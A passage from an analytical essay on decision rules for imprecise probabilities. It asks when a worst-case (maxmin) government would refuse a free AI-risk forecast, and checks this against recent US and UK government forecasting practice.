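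The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a slightly stricter rule, E-admissibility, under which an option is permissible only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. The two rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the probability of black is between 0.3 and 0.7, and someone can bet on black, bet on red or take a sure 0.45, where a correct bet pays 1. Under every distribution, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so the sure payment is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. The non-dominated-set rule permits it, because neither bet beats it under every distribution. If the person could also toss a coin to choose between the bets, doing so would be worth 0.5 under every distribution, and both rules would exclude the sure payment.

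Levi's rule also permits looking in the coin-toss problem, where the choice is between a bet worth exactly 0.10 beforehand and a sure 0.05. After heads, the bet is best if the probability of black is above 0.475, and the sure payment is best if it is lower. Both options are therefore permissible, and the same is true after tails. Under the distribution that gives black a probability of 0.7, looking could be worth anything from −0.125 to 0.275, depending on what the chooser does afterwards. Not looking is worth 0.10, or 0.08 in a variant where the chooser has to pay 0.02 to avoid looking. Both values lie inside that range, so Levi's rule allows the chooser to look or not in either version, whereas a maxmin chooser would have to pay the 0.02.

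Bradley and Steele argue that no rule for sets of probabilities can do better than this. A rule that ranks all options but departs from expected utility will sometimes require people to refuse information, for the reasons Wakker gave. The permissive rules avoid this requirement by leaving some options unranked. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly excluded theories with incomplete preferences from their critique, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

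The solution has its own problems. In the two-urn problem, the non-dominated-set rule permits the chooser to pay up to 1.5 to avoid hearing the name. Someone could pay 1.2 and then take a bet worth 1, for an expected loss of 0.2 under every distribution, when they could have listened, declined the bet and lost nothing. Even a maxmin chooser wouldn't pay that much. The permissive rules also don't explain Ellsberg's preferences, because they permit someone to prefer either the urn with known odds or the other one.

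The guarantee is also fragile, because it holds only if the chooser cannot predict which permissible option they will take. Levi allowed people to use a second criterion to choose among permissible options. Someone who uses the worst case as that criterion knows they will take the sure 0.05 however the coin lands. Looking is then worth 0.05 under every distribution, while paying 0.02 not to look is worth 0.08, so they must refuse the information. A settled habit of caution would have the same effect.

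### Trusting one's informed self

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that people with sets of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence, and looks for another sense in which they value it. He proposes that people value evidence if they defer to the person they would be after receiving it, as a patient defers to a doctor.

The obvious way to define deference has a problem, which the philosopher Roger White showed with a puzzle about a painted coin. Jack knows whether a statement is true, and you have no idea. He paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. He writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. You watch him toss the coin, and it lands with "true" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your probability for heads, which was exactly 1/2, now covers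 almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "false" had come up.

If deferring to someone means adopting their probabilities once you know them, you should adopt the whole range for heads before the toss, because you already know that your informed self will have it. Yet you also know that the coin is fair. Some philosophers have taken this as an argument against representing beliefs as sets of probabilities.

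Molinari replaces this requirement with one about bets. A bet is favourable for someone if it has a positive expected value under every distribution in their set. In his version, you defer to an expert if every bet is favourable for you on the supposition that it is favourable for the expert. He proves that anyone who updates prior by prior defers to their informed self in this sense, provided that no distribution in the set rules out any state. Under each distribution, a bet that has a positive expected value after each of several signals also has one given that one of those signals will arrive, because an average of positive numbers is positive.

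We can also state the principle using a sealed box. Suppose you have one of two options and could trade it for the box. The box contains the other option if your informed self would definitely prefer it, meaning that it is better under every updated distribution. Otherwise, the box contains the option you already have. Under the principle, you should prefer the box to your current option if there is any chance that the box contains the other one.

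This is a real sense of valuing evidence, but it is weakest in the cases where a maxmin chooser would refuse information. Molinari adds a bet to the painted-coin puzzle that pays $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth $5. After the toss, your informed self has no definite preference between betting and not betting, so the principle is satisfied trivially because there is nothing to defer to. If the box instead contained whatever a maxmin chooser would pick after seeing the coin, it would always contain "don't bet", which is worth nothing, and you would rather keep the bet. A maxmin chooser therefore trusts their informed self's definite preferences but not that self's choices. Molinari notes that supporters of maxmin may find his notion of a favourable bet inadequate, but he thinks there are independent reasons to reject their rule.

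His principles also cover only choices between two options, and he leaves open whether they can be extended to more. One obstacle is that two people can agree about every pair of options and still choose differently among three. Suppose one person thinks the probability of black is either 0.1 or 0.9, and another thinks it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The same bets are favourable for both. But if they can bet on black, bet on red or take a sure 0.55, Levi's rule permits only the second person to take the sure payment, because it is best only when the two colours are about equally likely, which the first person rules out.

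## When would a worst-case government turn down a free AI risk forecast?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to run a programme that prepares for a serious AI accident or attack. If the harm would otherwise occur, the programme is worth 3. If it wouldn't, the programme wastes money and is worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. Before deciding, the government can get a free forecast of whether the harm is coming. The forecasters will answer "harm" or "no harm", and they are equally accurate whether or not it is coming. Nobody else will act on their answer.

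The numbers in this case are only illustrative. The payoffs are the same as in Bradley and Steele's marble bet, so the programme is worth running, in expectation, when the probability of harm is above 1/4. Writers on AI policy often discuss worst-case rules, but none appears to have used the free-information result to ask whether a government should want a forecast.

### A forecast of unknown accuracy

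Suppose everyone agrees that the harm has a probability of 0.5, but nobody knows how accurate the forecasters are. Their accuracy could be anything from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1.

Without a forecast, the programme is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so a maxmin government runs it. If the forecasters say "harm", the probability of harm is at least 0.5, and the government still runs it. If they say "no harm", the probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The programme might then be worth −1, so the government cancels it.

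| Forecasters' accuracy | Run the programme whatever they say | Run it only if they say "harm" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.5 |

The government can foresee that if it asks, it will end up in the right-hand column. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 and not asking is worth 1, so the forecast is worth −0.5. As with the friend who named the colour of a ball, the worst case is that the forecasters are guessing, and the government then cancels a good programme half the time.

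An official who was sure how accurate the forecasters were would never turn them away, whatever accuracy she had in mind. If she put it below 75%, she would run the programme regardless of what they said. If she put it higher, she would follow their advice and expect to gain by it. The maxmin government refuses because it can't rule out either possibility. It would have no reason to refuse if it knew which side of 75% their accuracy was on.

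Evidence about accuracy therefore makes a forecast less harmful. If a track record showed that the forecasters were right at least 70% of the time, the loss from asking would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1. If the government could learn their exact accuracy before it heard the forecast, asking would never make it worse off. The government could test the forecasters on questions that will be settled within months, but skill at predicting next year's AI products may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

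Real forecasters usually give a probability instead of a yes or no. They are calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. A government that was certain its forecasters were calibrated would have no reason to refuse a forecast, because it would know the exact probability of harm after any answer. But nobody can directly check calibration on catastrophes, because there are no past cases to count.

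Eichberger and Pasichnichenko describe a similar problem, in which an investor must choose between two consultants and has only partial information about how reliable they are. In their model, the investor can have one attitude to doubts about the consultants' precision and another to the doubts that remain after hearing their advice. A government might likewise tolerate uncertainty about AI itself but be very wary of forecasters it can't assess.

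### When experts disagree about the risk

The agreed probability of 0.5 is the least realistic part of the example. Suppose instead that experts' probabilities of harm range from 0.1 to 0.9 and the government knows how accurate the forecasters are. Without a forecast, the programme's worst-case value is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so the government does nothing and gets 0.

If the forecasters are right 90% of the time and say "harm", even the lowest probability of harm rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The programme is then worth at least 1, so the government runs it. At the low end of the range, the chance of hearing "harm" is 18%, so the forecast is worth 0.18. If the forecasters are right 80% of the time, it is worth only 0.06. Below 75% it is worth nothing, because the most sceptical expert would still put the probability of harm below 1/4 after hearing "harm", and the government would do nothing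 whatever the forecast.

In this version the forecast can't hurt, even if its accuracy is unknown, because the government starts with a safe option that yields 0 whatever happens.

The next table covers cases between full agreement and wide disagreement. The forecast's accuracy is again somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and any probability of harm in the range can be paired with any accuracy.

| Probability of harm | Value without a forecast | Value with a forecast | Value of the forecast |
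|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let m be the lowest probability of harm that the government takes seriously. Without a forecast, the programme is worth 4m − 1. With a forecast, the worst case is that the forecasters are guessing, so the government drops the programme half the time and gets only half of its value. The forecast is therefore worth −(4m − 1)/2 if m is above 1/4, and zero otherwise. The highest probability that the government takes seriously doesn't affect this result.

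Disagreement among experts removes the reason to refuse a forecast only if the most sceptical of them thinks the programme isn't worth running. When the stakes are high, a programme can be worth running even if the loss it would avert is very unlikely. Suppose one costs 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000, while experts put the probability of that loss anywhere from 1% to 50%. The programme is worth at least 9 after its cost across that range, and a forecast of unknown accuracy would halve this minimum to 4.5. A maxmin government would therefore pay up to 4.5 not to hear the forecast, despite the disagreement among its experts.

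### Counting the harm itself

So far, the payoffs have measured the programme against doing nothing, as cost-benefit analysis usually does. This leaves out the harm that would occur anyway, which doesn't affect an expected-utility maximiser's choice, because subtracting the same amount from every option in a given state doesn't change their ranking. But a maxmin government may choose differently if it includes the harm, because it ranks options by their total payoffs in the worst case.

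Suppose the harm would be a loss of 4, and the programme costs 1 and prevents it completely. Doing nothing then has a payoff of −4 if the harm would occur and 0 if it wouldn't, while the programme has a payoff of −1 in both cases. As before, the programme is better by 3 in the first case and worse by 1 in the second.

The agreed probability of harm is again 0.5, and the forecasters' accuracy is again unknown. If they say "no harm", the probability of harm could still be as high as 0.5, so doing nothing has a worst-case value of −2. The programme is worth −1, so the government keeps it. It also keeps the programme if they say "harm". The forecast now has a value of 0 instead of −0.5, so the government has no reason to refuse it.

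This second way of counting seems closer to what people fear about AI, which is a catastrophe rather than a wasted budget. In the example where experts' probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9, the government would now run the programme if it had no forecast, because doing nothing could be worth −3.6. A forecast that is right 90% of the time is worthless, since the probability of harm could still be as high as 0.5 after a forecast of "no harm". The government would cancel the programme after a "no harm" forecast only if the forecasters were right more than about 96% of the time.

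A government that counts the harm may still refuse the forecast. If the programme costs 3 instead of 1, and the harm again has an agreed probability of 0.5, doing nothing is worth −2 and the programme is worth −3, so the government would rather do nothing. But if forecasters of unknown accuracy say "harm", the harm might be certain, which would make doing nothing worth −4, so the government would buy the programme. In the worst case the forecasters are guessing, and the government buys an overpriced programme half the time. Asking them is then worth −2.5, so the forecast again has a value of −0.5.

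In this version, the government that refuses the forecast would prefer not to act and fears a false alarm, whereas the government in the original version wanted to act and feared false reassurance.

If the programme removes only part of the harm, a government that folds back can still turn down the forecast even when it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose the harm would be a loss of 8, and a programme costing 1 would halve it. If the agreed probability of harm is 0.5, the programme is worth −3 without the forecast. Its worst-case value is −5 after a forecast of "harm" and −3 after "no harm". The two forecasts are equally likely, so a government that folds back values the programme at −4 if it asks for the forecast, even though it would run the programme either way. A government that valued the whole plan wouldn't mind asking.

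### Fixing the response in advance

In the original case, the government could avoid the loss by passing a law that requires the programme to continue regardless of the forecast. The programme would then be worth 1 with or without the forecast, so the government would lose nothing by asking for it.

That law makes the forecast harmless but also useless. A better law would require the programme to continue unless forecasters with a proven accuracy above 75% say "no harm". The worst-case value of the forecast is still 0, because the government still gets 1 if the forecasters never prove that accuracy, but it gets 1.5 if they turn out to be perfect.

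The law has to be hard to change, because once the forecasters have said "no harm", the programme might be worth −1 and a maxmin government would want to repeal the law. A contract with a cancellation fee might hold the government to its plan, or an independent agency could make the later decision. The agency would need to use one agreed probability, because if it followed the maxmin rule it would cancel the programme too.

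Some people already propose fixed responses for AI, though for different reasons. Holden Karnofsky has suggested "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model if it showed dangerous capabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use this proposal to ask how anyone could estimate the harm such a model might cause. An if-then commitment fixes the response to bad news, but the preparedness programme worth 1 needs protection from unreliable good news. Commitment also helps only if the government commits to the right plan. For the programme that costs 3, a law requiring the government to act whenever forecasters say "harm" would commit the government to the mistake it was trying to avoid.

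A fixed rule also does not remove the uncertainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes this point about rules for pacing AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Each rule fixes one outcome and lets another vary. Likewise, a law that keeps the preparedness programme running fixes the level of protection, but how much money is wasted depends on whether the harm was coming.

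In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a worst-case policy on AI that needs no commitment. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. The regulator wants the best guarantee it can get, whatever the firm learns and however willing it is to take risks. An adaptive speed limit provides this guarantee by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as it learns more. If the technology has finitely many possible levels, this is the only policy that provides the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

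The regulator in this model has no reason to refuse a free forecast either, because it applies worst-case reasoning only to the firm and assigns a single probability to the technology being bad. The payoff it can guarantee equals what it would expect if it controlled the technology itself, and by Good's theorem more information can't lower that expected payoff. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore show that a worst-case regulator can sometimes do without commitment, but not how it could when the probability of harm is itself in dispute.

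### Enlarging the set of priors

The other remedy is to make the prior set rectangular. In the original case, the forecasters say "harm" with probability 0.5 whatever their accuracy. The probability of harm is between 0.5 and 1 after a forecast of "harm", and between 0 and 0.5 after a forecast of "no harm". The smallest rectangular set allows any probability in the first range to go with any in the second, so the overall probability of harm can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

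At 0.25, the programme is worth 0, so not asking for the forecast is worth 0 instead of 1. Asking is still worth 0.5, because the government hears "harm" half the time and the programme is then worth at least 1. The value of the forecast therefore rises from −0.5 to 0.5.

As in the three-colour urn, though, the information looks better only because deciding without it looks worse. At a probability of 0.25, the forecasters would be guessing whenever they said "harm" but would always be right when they said "no harm". The government doesn't believe that the probability is 0.25 or that the forecasters are better at spotting one case than the other. If it adopted this set and then heard no forecast, it would be indifferent between cancelling the programme and keeping it, even though everyone agrees on a probability of harm that makes the programme worth 1.

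### Worst-case rules in the debate about AI policy

Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that when a technology carries a real risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome instead of waiting for precise numbers. He was answering computer scientists who had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to justify regulating AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" justifies regulating AI without conclusive evidence of the threat.

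Taken literally, Tokson's rule gives a government no reason to refuse a forecast. The rule compares the worst outcome of each policy, whereas maxmin expected utility compares the worst average. As long as forecasters can be wrong, both harm and no harm remain possible after either answer, so each policy's worst outcome stays the same. The government would ignore the forecast, but it wouldn't pay to avoid it. The argument against waiting for better evidence doesn't imply that governments should avoid evidence either. Tokson himself relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

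This literature also discusses ranges of probability, which can lead a worst-case government to refuse a free forecast. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls it "bounded uncertainty" when regulators know only that a probability lies within a band, such as 1% to 10%. He recommends breakeven analysis for some of these cases. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

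A maxmin government might turn down a forecast of unknown accuracy to protect a programme that passes this test. The programme is worth running at the lowest probability of harm anyone takes seriously, but a forecast of "no harm" could lower that probability below the break-even point. Sunstein doesn't draw this conclusion. He says that new information can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk, which may be a reason to delay a decision, though delay can also lead to deaths.

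Some alternatives to maxmin would lead to the same refusal. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) surveys methods US agencies could use for catastrophes whose probability they can't estimate, including "runaway AI". Farber sees several advantages in α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values, with a weight of α on the worst. One is that officials and the public can see how pessimistic the government is being.

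In the original example, a government that puts a weight α of 0.5 or less on the worst case keeps the programme after a forecast of "no harm", so the forecast doesn't make it worse off. If α is higher, it cancels the programme. The plan of acting only on "harm" has an expected value between 0.5 and 1.5, so asking for the forecast is worth 1.5 − α and not asking is worth 1. The forecast is therefore worth 0.5 − α, which is −0.1 when α is 0.6 and −0.5 when α is 1. Any government that gives more weight to the worst case than to the best would refuse the forecast.

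Farber also discusses robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND that doesn't rank policies by their worst case alone. Analysts test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find where it fails and then revise it. With this method, a forecast could show the government where a programme is weak before it decides whether to cancel the programme. Farber treats early information as valuable, and cites an estimate that early knowledge of climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product.

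Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects worst-case rules. He argues that officials can't avoid using probabilities, because even doing nothing is a bet that the costs of acting would exceed the benefits, so they should make their estimates explicit and improve them. He also argues that either choice may risk catastrophe, since AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases, so a worst-case rule may not clearly favor one choice. He proposes that agencies report each year on catastrophic risks, with expert estimates of their probability.

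A government that followed this advice and chose a single probability would never have reason to refuse a free forecast, though that guarantee would be only as reliable as the probability it chose. There is no consensus on which approach governments or companies should use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem how to make trade-offs about the most advanced AI systems when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

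### How well AI risk fits the conditions

The result justifies a refusal only if the government already favours a policy that works as a hedge, the forecast would undo the hedge, and the government can't commit to its plan. Its prior set also can't be rectangular with respect to the forecast. In the original example, the programme is a hedge because of the agreed probability of 0.5. High accuracy makes the programme more valuable after a forecast of "harm" and less valuable after "no harm", and these effects cancel out until the government hears the forecast.

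AI risk fits the first condition poorly if the hedge must come from an agreed probability. Small disagreements about the probability of each step towards a catastrophe can produce a very large disagreement about the probability of the catastrophe itself. Tokson suggests estimating extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities that people will build AI far more capable than humans, that it will not share human goals, and that humanity will then die out. If experts put each of these between 0.2 and 0.8, the product ranges from 0.008 to 0.512.

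Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to forecast disasters from the most advanced AI, which in their view analysts can't yet even list. With drugs or climate change, analysts mostly know what could go wrong, and their main difficulty is estimating how likely it is. Under the proposal, some teams would invent detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, so that the list grows over time. Such a forecast can reveal a possibility the government had never considered. Neither Good's theorem nor the maxmin result covers this case, because both assume the decision-maker starts with a complete list of states and then narrows it down.

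A policy can meet the first condition without an agreed probability. A cheap programme against a very large loss may be worth running at every probability in the range, as in the example with experts at 1% and 50%. The second condition also looks plausible, because nobody has a long record of forecasting AI catastrophes and the government has little basis for narrowing down the forecasters' accuracy. But the government would refuse a forecast in this case only if it measures the programme against doing nothing. If it counts the catastrophe itself as a loss, it keeps a cheap and fully effective programme whatever the forecasters say, so it has no reason to refuse. That leaves policies that are expensive or only partly effective, and it is much harder for everyone to agree on whether to adopt or reject one of those.

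How forecasters present their results also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts of human-level AI to prepare for a range of futures rather than to find one number to plan around, and linking forecasts to the choices that governments face. A government that takes this advice might decide what it would do in each scenario before it hears which one the forecasters think most likely. That makes it easier to stick to a plan, but the government could still change its mind later unless it has given up the power to do so.

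Lack of commitment is probably the easiest condition for AI policy to meet, since most governments can reverse their own programmes. But a government that can't commit to a policy may also be unable to commit to avoiding forecasts. Epoch AI and METR, which study AI progress, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, all publish their findings. A government that declines to commission a forecast may still hear one from somebody else, and it will have had less chance to test that forecaster's accuracy.

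## Does the result explain what governments do about AI forecasts?

The result probably doesn't explain what governments do about AI forecasts, judging by their actions in 2025 and 2026. The US and British governments asked for several studies of where advanced AI is heading. There is no public record of either turning down a forecast for fear that it would lead them to abandon a good policy. The US government did close an office that produced long-range forecasts, but it didn't mention AI in its stated reasons.

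### What Washington asked for

The most explicit request came from the U.S. Congress in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up, by April 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse "the forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people at most kinds of thinking. It must also assess where rival countries are heading and draw up a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish everything except a classified annex. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar committee in a July 2025 bill (U.S. Congress, 2025).

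Congress gave no reason in Section 1535 for wanting this work. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the committee's job as forecasting AI development, but the section's wording is looser. Members could satisfy it by studying other people's forecasts, and they don't have to give a probability. The requirement is also better evidence about Congress than about the Defense Department, which might never have asked for a forecast on its own.

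Separately, the White House's AI task force agreed at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover threats to computer systems and essential services, the misuse of biology and of other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and what the task force calls "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Nobody has announced whether the advisers will give probabilities.

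According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force also wants AI developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems, and one of its leaders is building a system for this. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Officials who feared how they might react to bad or reassuring news would be unlikely to demand more of it, although incident reports aren't forecasts.

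### The office that closed

The Strategic Futures Group was the long-range forecasting arm of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the US intelligence agencies. Its main job was to write the Global Trends report every four years. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group in 2025.

Her office, ODNI, explained the decision in a fact sheet. It accused officials of using the group to push a partisan agenda, and said Gabbard's staff had found that a draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards of analysis. Saving money was a general aim of the reorganisation, but probably not the main reason for this closure. The fact sheet gives savings figures for four other bodies that Gabbard cut back or merged, but not for the Strategic Futures Group.

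Former officials gave the *New York Times* a different account. They believed that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* (Straight Arrow News). The two accounts disagree about who was politically motivated, but in neither was anyone worried that an unreliable forecast might lead the government to abandon a policy it should keep.

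The order of events also doesn't fit the maxmin account well. A maxmin chooser refuses information before it arrives, but Gabbard's staff rejected the draft after reading it. Closing the group did stop later editions before anyone could read them, so the account remains possible. However, the National Intelligence Council went on issuing warnings, including in the annual threat assessment it prepared, which ODNI (2026) published the following March with "strategic warning" among its stated purposes.

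Gabbard also told IARPA, the agencies' research arm, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that "may or may not be relevant". Her objection was that long-range work may be useless, which is a much more ordinary reason not to fund it than a belief that it would do harm.

### Britain's trends and scenarios

The British government has paid for a lot of information about advanced AI, though it has mostly avoided the word "forecast". Its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, and in December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The report found that the length of cybersecurity tasks a model could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

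The AI Security Institute warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast", because its tests don't capture everything that determines an AI system's effects in the real world. But readers can extend the trend themselves, and three more doublings over two years would mean tasks eight times as long. By May 2026 the institute was reporting on its blog that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had beaten the earlier trend. It had also come close to commissioning a forecast in 2024, when it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about their differing predictions for the automation of AI research.

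In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government said it published the trends for transparency, public understanding and responsible debate. It also said it would use the findings in policy decisions. In the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, said the job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". Her remark suggests a preference for measurement over prediction, though she didn't say that the government had turned down any predictions.

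A second body, the Government Office for Science, looks further ahead. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, from one in which AI progress slows to one in which it accelerates sharply and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. The report is meant to help departments test policies against each future. The office decided that estimating how likely the scenarios are was outside the scope of the work.

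This is the nearest thing in the British record to declining a forecast, and the document makes the reasoning fairly clear. The office distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says cannot "be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Sunstein, by contrast, thinks new information can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk. If the office is right, putting probabilities on the scenarios would add nothing. But its argument doesn't imply that a forecast has negative value, which is the reason a maxmin government refuses one.

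The office does make some predictions, though not numerical ones. It expects AI systems to "likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030 and a few large firms to keep their hold on the market for the most advanced models.

The Government Office for Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, written in 2023 and published in 2025, deliberately left out any largely benign future. A government afraid of false reassurance might make that choice, but the omission is weak evidence of that fear. The 2026 set includes a future in which AI causes less disruption than expected, and a minister can't conclude from any set of scenarios without likelihoods that the harm isn't coming.

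### Declining to commission and declining to look

Governments often hear forecasts they did not commission. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of when dangerous capabilities might arrive. British officials evidently read this kind of work, since the 2026 scenarios cite METR's estimate that the most advanced models went from completing four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour ones in February 2026.

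Officials also have their own probabilities. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of serving and former officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents were working or had worked in the US Defense Department. The answers of dozens of people don't measure opinion across the government, but they do show that people who would handle a forecast are familiar with the idea of putting a number on this risk.

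International reports make forecasts and evidence even harder to avoid. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the AI Security Institute houses the report's secretariat. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The report aims to bring together scientific evidence for policymakers without recommending particular policies, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in the summer of 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes.

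The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the second. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed this, and the US government doesn't appear to have given a public reason. American officials can still read the report for free, so the decision doesn't amount to refusing information.

Not commissioning a forecast protects a maxmin government only if it would otherwise hear no forecasts. If outsiders' forecasts of unknown accuracy will reach it anyway, declining to commission one doesn't prevent the harm, and the government has a reason to spend money finding out how accurate the forecasters are. In the earlier example of the preparedness programme, learning the forecasters' exact accuracy first was enough to make the forecast harmless. The maxmin account therefore predicts that a government surrounded by published forecasts would commission tests of them. A government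 that commissions nothing is, if anything, behaving less like a maxmin chooser.

### Simpler reasons for not asking

The most obvious alternative explanation is that a serious forecast takes money and experts' time, both of which are scarce. This can explain why a government doesn't commission a forecast, but not why it would refuse a free one.

Distrust of the forecasters is harder to separate from maxmin, because the maxmin refusal also depends on doubts about accuracy. Officials who simply think the forecasters are poor can listen and ignore the forecast, whereas a maxmin government expects to act on it, because once it hears "no harm" it can't rule out that the forecasters are good. Officials in either position might complain that a forecast was unreliable, so the complaint alone doesn't show which position they hold. ODNI's criticism of the Global Trends draft is an example, although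 ODNI alleged bias more than error.

A forecast is also worthless to a government that would follow the same policy whatever the forecast. There's no sign that the White House task force is in this position. Stan notes, citing a Bloomberg report, that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. But it commissioned the risk report while it was still deciding what to do.

Political and legal exposure is a stronger rival explanation. Once a forecast of serious harm is on file, opponents, courts and public inquiries can ask why ministers didn't act. The information then isn't free in the sense that Good's theorem requires, so an expected-utility maximiser could refuse it too. The former officials gave this kind of explanation for the Global Trends closure.

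Governments worried about exposure would want to keep forecasts private at first, and some British work was published only after a delay. The first AI scenarios took more than a year to appear in public. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the AI Security Institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Neither the institute nor the body responsible for the scenarios gave embarrassment or legal risk as the reason. The institute does withhold details of its most dangerous tests, and says this is to prevent misuse. Whatever the reason for the delays, those two years count against the maxmin account, because a government was paying for private information about where AI was going.

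Finally, a government may leave others to collect evidence about AI. The evidence is much the same in Canberra as in London, so it makes sense for countries to share the cost of collecting it. Australia's part in the international report is consistent with this, though the department doesn't say it took part to avoid commissioning its own report.

### Offers that would separate the explanations

These explanations all predict that a government won't pay for forecasts, so we can't distinguish them by what it fails to commission, but we could by how it responds to a free offer. The table shows what a government would do under each explanation if forecasters offered their work at no charge. In the last column, the government has first bound itself to keep its present policy whatever the forecast turns out to be.

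| Reason for not commissioning | Private forecast | Published forecast | Private forecast, response fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin without commitment | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Cost | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Distrust of accuracy | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind |
| Policy that no forecast would change | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind |
| Political or legal exposure | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
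| Reliance on others' work | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the maxmin government refuses a free, private forecast. Real offers are never quite this clean, though. Somebody has to read the forecast, and it might leak. Officials may also worry about a later inquiry into what they privately knew. A refusal would therefore need a second test, in which the government fixes its response and then gets the same offer again. That removes the maxmin reason for refusing and leaves the reading time and the risk of a leak as they were. (It works only for a government that values whole plans, since one that folds back might still refuse.)

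Exposure could confound even this test, because ministers who have committed to a rule can defend themselves by saying they followed it. It would help to offer a forecast for publication after the response is fixed. A maxmin government should accept this offer too, but one afraid of embarrassment would probably still hesitate.

Another check is how a government responds to evidence about the forecasters. Suppose it refuses a free forecast, then learns for certain that the forecasters are mediocre. A maxmin government would now accept the forecast, because it could safely ignore it. A government that had refused because of cost or distrust would be even less interested.

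No government is known to have faced this set of offers. The closest real case may be the American arrangements for examining new AI models before release. A Semafor columnist argued that the arrangements' real use is to give the US government early knowledge of what's coming, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he's right, officials are seeking early, private information about AI, and the maxmin account fails its first test. But this is one commentator's reading, and a model's test results may not bear on any policy the government already has.

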